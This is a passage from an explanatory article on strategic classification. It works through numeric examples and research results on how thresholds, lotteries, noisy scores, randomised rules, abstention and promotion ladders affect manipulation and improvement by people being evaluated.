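Adding more levels doesn't remove this limit. The higher an agent's attribute, the more she has to relearn each round. Higher levels bring larger total rewards, but missing one test can move her down by only one level, so the loss from a missed test doesn't grow. Suppose she forgets a fifth of her attribute each round, each point of improvement reduces her payoff by 0.8, and each level adds 1 to the reward. At an attribute of 50, she would have to relearn 10 points every round, which would reduce her payoff by 8, while dropping one level would reduce it by only 1 in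 that round.

### Thresholds at which forgetting and the leg-up cancel

The leg-up effect can remove this limit, because each level adds more to the agent's attribute than the one below. If an agent stays at level $l$ without making any effort, her attribute moves towards the point where the leg-up exactly replaces what she forgets. Huang and colleagues put each threshold at that point:

$$\mu_l=\frac{\delta\,(l-1)}{1-\gamma}.$$

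Their theorem gives the sequence as $\delta l/(1-\gamma)$, which numbers the levels differently. They use the version with $l-1$ in their explanation and in a simulated example, and it matches a ladder whose bottom level is level 1 and has no leg-up.

With a retention factor of 0.8 and a leg-up of half a point per level, the thresholds above the bottom level are 2.5, 5, 7.5 and so on. A student who starts at 0 learns 2.5 points and moves up to the second level. She then forgets half a point and gains half a point from the leg-up, so she starts the next round at 2.5. She learns another 2.5 points to reach the third level, where she forgets one point and gains one. The leg-up offsets her forgetting at every level, so she never has to relearn anything.

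The reward has to make each step worthwhile. If a point of improvement costs 0.8, a step of 2.5 points costs 2. With a discount factor of 0.8, an extra reward of $r$ in this round and every later one is worth $r/(1-0.8)=5r$ now. The reward per level must therefore be at least 0.4. In general, the condition is

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{1-\beta}{1-\gamma}\,c^+\delta.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that if the reward is lower than this, no set of thresholds meets all of the evaluator's aims. Closer thresholds would make each step easier, but they would lie below the balance points. An agent could then fake a promotion and let the leg-up carry her past the threshold. If the thresholds are above the balance points, an agent who reaches one slips back below it unless she keeps working.

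The cost of manipulation must also be high enough. In the example, a faked point must cost at least about 0.38, compared with 0.29 under the effective-cost condition. If the cost is too low, an agent can repeatedly let itself drop a level, as the agent described earlier did from level 5. Its thresholds of 4, 8, 12 and 16 came from this formula, but a faked point cost 0.365, below the required minimum of 0.475.

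If both conditions hold, agents can reach any target through improvement alone. Huang and colleagues prove that this ladder is the shortest possible when the reward is exactly at its minimum, and argue that it is close to the shortest for very high targets. With larger rewards, an evaluator may need fewer levels because the thresholds can be further apart.

The ladder can still be impractically long. A target of 10 takes four promotions with a leg-up of 0.5 points per level, but 200 with a leg-up of 0.01, because the thresholds are then only 0.05 points apart. The result also depends on the leg-up growing by the same amount at every level. If better teaching and other opportunities could never add more than 2 points a round, the leg-up could sustain an attribute of at most 10, and an agent above that would again have to work to replace what she forgot.

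### How many levels did the simulations favour?

Huang and colleagues also simulated an evaluator who can accept some manipulation, values accurate decisions and higher attributes, and counts the rewards as a cost. For four combinations of costs, they searched for the best ladder with two to eight levels. The retention and discount factors were both 0.8, and the leg-up was 0.01.

| Cost of a point of improvement | Cost of a point of manipulation | Levels | Reward per level | Top threshold | Evaluator's payoff |
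|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 6 | 1.80 | 10.76 | 630.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 7 | 2.51 | 11.92 | 629.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 4.48 | 11.98 | 628.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.63 | 7.98 | 107.9 |

In the first three cases, agents improved all the way to the top. The evaluator's payoff was almost the same with two levels as with six or seven, so there was no single best number of levels. When manipulation was fairly easy but improvement was still worthwhile, the evaluator chose one high threshold with a large reward. An agent at that threshold had to replace what she forgot, which lowered her payoff by about 1.9 a round, well below the reward of 4.48.

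In the fourth case, described earlier, the agent stalled at level 5. The evaluator used as many levels as it could, but this did not make up for how easy it was to manipulate.

These designs depend on how the researchers weighted the evaluator's aims. One attribute point counted 500 times as much as one unit of reward, so offering large rewards barely detracted from those aims. An employer who pays real salaries might prefer smaller rewards and different thresholds. The search method also isn't guaranteed to find the best design in each case.

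The only real data in Huang and colleagues' simulations were American credit scores, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 10 and used as the agents' initial attributes. They chose the costs, retention, patience, leg-up and rewards themselves, and the model determined how agents responded. The simulations therefore show how the design changes under different assumptions, but they don't test whether real borrowers would improve on such a ladder.

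### When the evaluator misjudges its agents

Under the first of these designs, an evaluator that overestimated retention by 10% lost 82.4% of its payoff, and all agents manipulated.

If the evaluator overestimates by 10% how much agents retain, it expects them to forget 12% each round instead of 20%, and so underestimates by 40% how much they will have to relearn. It therefore sets thresholds that are harder to maintain than it expects.

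Errors about manipulation did less harm. When the evaluator overestimated the cost of manipulation by 30%, the payoff fell by 12% and agents still didn't manipulate. Overestimating the cost of improvement by 30% caused no measurable loss.

An evaluator can also estimate the cost of improvement correctly for most agents but underestimate it for one group. As mentioned earlier, almost everyone manipulated when the evaluator underestimated this cost by 30%, taking it to be 0.56 a point when it was actually 0.8, or about 43% higher. A group whose cost exceeded the evaluator's estimate by that much would respond in the same way, even if the ladder worked well for everyone else.

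## Does it help to blur the threshold?

With a fixed threshold, an applicant who is one point short can get a place by faking that point. If her chance of admission instead rises gradually with her score, each faked point improves her chance only a little, and faking may not be worth the effort.

### A chance that rises with the score

In the example of the college with 1,000 qualified and 1,000 unqualified applicants, a place is worth 10 units of effort and faking a point takes 1 unit. Suppose the college rejects everyone who scores below 47, admits everyone who scores 57 or more, and holds a lottery for those in between, with the chance of a place rising by 10 percentage points for each point of score. An applicant who scores 50 has a 30% chance. She could make admission certain by faking seven points, but the extra 70 percentage points are worth 7 units to her, which is the same as the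 effort of faking. Nobody gains by manipulating, and if the chance rose slightly less with each point, manipulating would leave applicants worse off.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, judge a rule by its accuracy minus the effort that qualified agents spend on manipulation. Counting effort worth one place as equal to one mistake, the college's options compare as follows:

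| Rule | Expected mistakes | Effort of qualified applicants, in places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 52 | 405 | 21 | 426 |
| Threshold of 59.5 (lowest total for a fixed threshold) | 176 | 110 | 286 |
| Threshold of 62 (fewest mistakes) | 160 | 142 | 302 |
| Lottery between 47 and 57 | 181 | 0 | 181 |

Braverman and Garg prove that, on this measure, there is always a rule under which nobody manipulates that does at least as well as any other rule. They assume that lowering a score takes no effort and that faking in two steps never takes less effort than faking in one. The proof converts any rule into one that gives agents no reason to manipulate. With a threshold of 57, an applicant at 54 fakes three points and gains a net 7. The college can instead give her a 70% chance of admission without any faking, which is also worth 7 to her. If she is qualified, the college loses as much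 in accuracy as she saves in effort. If she is unqualified, the college loses nothing, because it admits her less often. Doing this for every applicant turns the threshold of 57 into the lottery in the table.

The result depends on the college giving effort at least as much weight as mistakes. A college that cares only about mistakes would choose a threshold of 62.

Randomness can also reduce mistakes when the evaluator can't raise the threshold far enough. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the agents are unqualified and score 1, half are qualified and score 2, and 2 is the highest possible score. An agent who fakes the extra point loses half the value of being accepted. If the evaluator accepts only a score of 2, all the unqualified agents fake it, and half the evaluator's decisions are wrong. If it also accepts a random half of those who score 1, unqualified agents gain nothing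 by faking, and only a quarter of its decisions are wrong.

### Why noise is easier to keep to than a lottery

Once the agents in this example have reported their true scores, the evaluator could avoid all mistakes by cancelling the lottery and accepting only those with a score of 2. Frankel and Kartik's flatter rule creates a similar temptation, and Braverman and Garg prove that the temptation exists for every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one.

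Competition again makes commitment harder, and colleges would also have to coordinate their lotteries. If the lotteries are independent, an applicant with a 50% chance at each of three colleges has an 87.5% chance of getting into at least one.

The evaluator can avoid the temptation by making the score itself less precise. Suppose a cruder test gives qualified agents a 2 every time and unqualified agents a 1 or a 2 with equal probability. The evaluator accepts everyone who scores 2. An unqualified agent already has a 50% chance of being accepted, so manipulating isn't worth the effort, and the evaluator is again right 75% of the time. This time it has no reason to change its mind, because two thirds of the agents with a 2 are qualified, none of those with a 1 are, and it has no better information.

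This example is a favorable case, because the noise never lowers a qualified agent's score, whereas ordinary luck can. Braverman and Garg show that symmetric noise can help too, including when manipulation is harder for one of two equally qualified groups. With precise scores and a single threshold, the rule is less accurate for the smaller group whether manipulation is easier or harder for it, provided the difference isn't extreme. With enough noise, neither group manipulates and the rule is equally accurate for both. In some cases it is also more accurate overall than with precise scores.

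### Drawing from several rules

An evaluator who scores many things can randomise between whole rules. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study an evaluator that announces a set of rules and draws one afresh for each agent. Suppose a college will judge each applicant on either a portfolio or an interview, with equal probability, and a place is worth 10. This can discourage manipulation in three ways:

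- An applicant could fake either one for 6. She would do so for a certain place, but not for a 50% chance, which is worth only 5.
- Another could fake the portfolio for 3 and the interview for 6. She fakes only the portfolio, so she gets in half the time.
- A third has a good enough portfolio already and could fake the interview for 6. She settles for the 50% chance she has.

The mixture helps the college if these applicants are mostly unqualified. It hurts qualified applicants who are good at only one of the two.

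Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of two rules on data about house prices, credit and card fraud, with simulated manipulation. The mixtures were more accurate than the best single rule by up to 15 percentage points for house prices, 8 for credit and 13 for card fraud, but only when manipulation was neither very easy nor very hard. Mixing more than two rules added little.

### Why secrecy wears off

Hiding a fixed rule also leaves agents unsure what to fake, but they can learn from one another. If one applicant reports passing with 62 and another failing with 58, everyone knows the threshold lies between 58 and 62. Geary and Gouk simulated agents who pooled their results, with 5% of the reports wrong. At first, hiding a single rule worked at least as well as the announced mixture. On the card-fraud data, the hidden rule lost its advantage within 100 reports and then did worse than the mixture.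 Under the mixture, pooled results can't reveal which rule the next agent will face, because that rule hasn't been drawn yet.

Hiding the rule can even increase the evaluator's errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the extra error from hiding a rule instead of publishing it, and gives a condition under which this price is positive. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers an evaluator that keeps revising a hidden rule while agents respond to its past rules, as applicants do when they look up last year's cutoffs. With the least favourable sequence of agents, the evaluator makes many times more mistakes than if it had announced each rule. The multiple can be around ten if every past rule keeps 90% of its weight in agents' minds from one round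 to the next. Typical losses may be much smaller.

As a compromise between publishing the rule and hiding it, the evaluator in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) publishes a range of possible rules that includes the true one. If a school says only that the pass mark is between 55 and 65, a cautious student won't fake points unless she can reach 65. Geary and Gouk find that this protection also fades once agents can tell the possible rules apart, although agents may have to test the rule deliberately when manipulation is easy.

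An employer can also leave open how much each task will count. Meyer, Ederer and Holden, in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, consider an agent who knows which of two tasks is easier for her and wants to concentrate on it. If she dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will earn more, she divides her effort more evenly. But she also bears more risk for the same total effort, and the employer may have to pay her for that.

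### A test that relies on some falsification

All the rules so far are meant to discourage manipulation. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) show in *Test Design under Falsification* that an evaluator who cares only about making the right decisions should design the test so that qualified agents manipulate and unqualified ones don't.

One of their examples is vehicle emissions, which some carmakers falsified with software that made cars run cleaner during tests. Suppose a regulator scores cars for cleanliness and wants to approve those whose true cleanliness level is at least 50. True levels are spread evenly from 30 to 60, and 60 is also the highest possible score. Approval is worth 10 to the maker, and each faked point costs 0.5.

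If the regulator approved every car that scored 50, makers would fake up to 20 points, and every car would pass. Raising the threshold to 60 would still let through all cars from 40 upwards. The optimal test starts with this stricter standard and adds a second element:

1. The regulator approves a score of 60 for certain.
2. It gives each lower score just enough chance of approval that the maker gains nothing by faking its way to 60. A maker at 44 would have to spend 8 for an approval worth 10, a net gain of 2, so the regulator gives a score of 44 a 20% chance.
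3. Makers between 40 and 60 are now indifferent between honesty and faking a 60. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that they choose what suits the regulator: those below 50 stay honest, and those from 50 upwards fake.

| True level | Cost of faking a 60 | Chance if honest | What the maker does | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 11 | 0% | stays honest | 0% |
| 44 | 8 | 20% | stays honest | 20% |
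| 48 | 6 | 40% | stays honest | 40% |
| 50 | 5 | 50% | fakes 10 points | 100% |
| 56 | 2 | 80% | fakes 4 points | 100% |

The regulator doesn't have to rely entirely on makers of clean cars choosing to fake when they are indifferent. It can give them a definite reason to fake by lowering the chance that an honest score between 50 and 59 will pass.

Approving an honest 50 for certain would spare these makers the trouble, but the regulator would then have to approve dirtier cars more often. A maker at 48 could fake two points at a cost of 1, so the regulator would have to give it a 90% chance of approval to keep it honest. A maker at 44 would need a 70% chance. The regulator can keep the dirty cars' chances much lower by making certain approval harder to reach.

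In many economic models, a designer can achieve any possible outcome with a scheme under which everyone is honest, a result known as the *revelation principle*. The designer works out how agents would have misreported and gives them the same outcome for telling the truth. The principle fails here because the cost of faking separates clean cars from dirty ones. A maker pays 5 to reach 60 from 50 but 8 to reach it from 44, and a scheme that spares makers this cost also loses the information. Braverman and Garg reach the opposite conclusion about honesty because they count the effort of qualified agents as a loss. Perez-Richet and Skreta's regulator ignores that effort, which they find can consume more than half of what agents would gain if the regulator could see the truth.

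The test also puts honest makers at a disadvantage. A maker that has a car at 50 and refuses to cheat has a 50% chance of approval, while a competitor that has an identical car and cheats is certain of it.

### How the best test changes with the cost of faking

The optimal test depends on how much a faked point costs:

| True level | Final chance at a cost of 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
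| 38 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 44 | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 48 | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 50 or more | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If each point costs 1, makers at 50 or above can afford to reach 60 and the others can't. The regulator can therefore use a strict standard of 60 and make no mistakes, without any randomness.

At 0.25, the regulator has to turn away half the clean cars. If it always approved a score of 60, even a maker at 30 would need a 25% chance of approval to stay honest. Reducing every car's chance of approval by 50 percentage points, with a minimum of zero, shuts out all cars below 40. In this model, the regulator's gain from approving a car is the car's level minus 50. The remaining cars have an average level of 50, so the reduction doesn't change the regulator's total gain from them. If faking were free, the regulator couldn't learn anything from any test.

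Cheaper faking can therefore hurt the makers too. When the cost falls from 0.5 to 0.25, every car's chance halves.

The regulator can keep to this rule more easily than to an ordinary lottery if a separate testing body runs the test and reports only "approve" or "reject". Perez-Richet and Skreta show that whoever makes the final decision then does best to follow the recommendation. The testing body still has to carry out the random draws as announced. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024), a preliminary follow-up, allows agents to differ in gaming ability or in how much they dislike lying. In several leading cases, the best scheme needs only a published chance of approval for each score.

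### What detection adds

Suppose the regulator can see how much a maker has falsified, but not for which cars. If it could commit to rejecting every car from any maker that falsified, no maker would falsify. Perez-Richet and Skreta ask what the regulator can do without that commitment, when it approves any group of cars in which the good ones at least balance the bad.

Suppose a carmaker has 60 clean models and 120 dirty ones, approving a dirty model does as much harm as approving a clean one does good, and falsification is free. With a plain pass-or-fail test, the carmaker disguises 60 dirty models as clean. The models that pass are then half clean and half dirty, so the regulator approves them all and gains nothing from the test.

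Adding a borderline grade changes this. Clean models and dirty models disguised as clean get the borderline grade a third of the time and otherwise pass. Undisguised dirty models get it a sixth of the time and otherwise fail.

| | Maker is honest | Maker disguises 60 dirty models |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40 clean, 0 dirty: approved | 40 clean, 40 dirty: approved |
| Borderline | 20 clean, 20 dirty: approved | 20 clean, 30 dirty: rejected |
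| Fail | 0 clean, 100 dirty: rejected | 0 clean, 50 dirty: rejected |
| Models approved | 80 | 80 |

Cheating gets 40 more of the maker's models into the top grade, but the maker loses all 40 in the borderline grade, because the regulator knows that this grade now contains too many dirty cars. If the maker disguised fewer models, it would do worse than by being honest, and disguising more would make the top grade worthless too. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this loss of value *devaluation*.

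The regulator approves 60 clean models and 20 dirty ones, a result two thirds as good for the regulator as the one it would get with perfect information. More grades improve the result further, although in their calculations three grades achieved at least 80% of the value of the best possible test. They assume that the regulator sees the amount of falsification perfectly. They expect, but do not show, that the method would still work with imperfect detection.

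### Declining to decide

An evaluator can also blur the threshold by refusing to decide close cases, for instance by sending them to a human reviewer. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies this option for agents who can manipulate but not improve.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, agents are qualified from 50 upwards, and each would fake up to 20 points to be accepted. If the evaluator uses a cutoff of 50, everyone from 30 to 50 fakes enough points to be accepted, and 20% of its decisions are wrong. Now suppose it abstains between 30 and 70. An agent then has to reach 70 to be accepted, which is more than 20 points away for every unqualified agent. Qualified agents between 50 and 70 fake the points they lack. The evaluator abstains on those between 30 and 50, who are 20% of all agents, and makes no mistakes about the rest. If each abstention counts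 as 0.3 of a mistake, its loss falls from 20% to the equivalent of a 6% error rate.

If abstaining is more than half as bad as a mistake, the best band runs from 40 to 60. Everyone inside it then fakes a score of 60, so the evaluator never has to abstain, and 10% of its decisions are wrong.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the option to abstain never hurts an evaluator who uses it optimally, since the evaluator can always choose not to abstain. But they keep the original cutoff fixed. In this example, an evaluator free to move the cutoff could set it at 70 and make no mistakes without abstaining, so the benefit comes from the higher cutoff. Abstention is more useful in its own right when scores are an unreliable guide to who is qualified, although in their simulations noise also made it less effective at protecting the evaluator from manipulation.

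Abstention can increase the total amount that unqualified agents fake when faking is easy. If agents would fake up to 75 points and the evaluator considers abstaining less than half as bad as a mistake, its best choice is to accept only a score of 100. Unqualified agents who manipulate then fall from half of all agents to a quarter. But they fake 62.5 points on average instead of 25, so their total rises by a quarter.

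### Unequal treatment of equal scores

Two applicants with the same score can get different results in a lottery, and Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid this. Noisy scores avoid the legal problem but may not avoid the moral one, because two equally able applicants can still get different results. The luck is harder to see because it is already in their scores.

Geary and Gouk reply that a fixed rule isn't fair either once people manipulate it. A threshold high enough to keep out manipulators also rejects qualified people, often those least able to manipulate. They accept that a lottery is credible only if the evaluator draws as announced, which may require an audit or a draw that the public can check. Their fairness argument is strongest near the threshold, where the score is a poor guide to who is qualified. It is weaker when the evaluator has to reject half of its clearly qualified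 applicants, as the regulator does when faking is very easy.

### Does blurring weaken the reward for improvement?

The college's lottery makes each extra point worth 1 unit of effort. If a point of real improvement takes 2 units, nobody will improve. With a fixed threshold and no way to cheat, everyone within five points of the threshold would improve. But when applicants can fake a point with 1 unit of effort, they don't improve in a single round under a fixed threshold either, so the lottery doesn't reduce improvement in that case.

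With repeated tests, a gradual rule can encourage improvement without encouraging manipulation. In the promotion-relegation example, improvement cost 0.8 a point and manipulation 0.7. Suppose each extra point of score raised the expected reward by 0.5. Faking a point would not be worthwhile, because 0.5 is less than the 0.7 it cost. A point of real improvement would also raise later scores, so it would be worth about 1.39 in total, more than the 0.8 it cost, as long as the agent stayed in the range where her chances were rising.

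Where all effort is valuable, blurring the threshold can leave the evaluator worse off. In Liu and colleagues' model of competition for school places, adding randomness to admissions reduces the pressure on applicants, but the school admits lower-scoring students. The randomness also narrows the gaps in welfare and admission rates between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, so a government might accept this trade-off even though the school would not.

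In *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, Augias and Perez-Richet (2023) find that random selection can encourage people to invest more in real improvement, especially those at the top. This makes sense because a gradual rule gives people who would already pass a reason to keep improving. But Augias and Perez-Richet also prove that a fixed pass mark is still best for an evaluator who values the attribute itself, when agents can improve but not manipulate.

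Uncertainty about what a test covers can also help or hurt, depending on how hard learning is. Suppose a test will cover 10 of 100 topics, and knowing a tested topic is worth 10 units of effort to a student. If she doesn't know which topics will come up, learning any one of them is worth 1 unit on average. If each topic takes her 0.5 units to learn, she will learn all 100 without a list of tested topics, but only 10 with one. If each topic takes 2 units, she will learn nothing without the list and 10 topics with it. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning hard.
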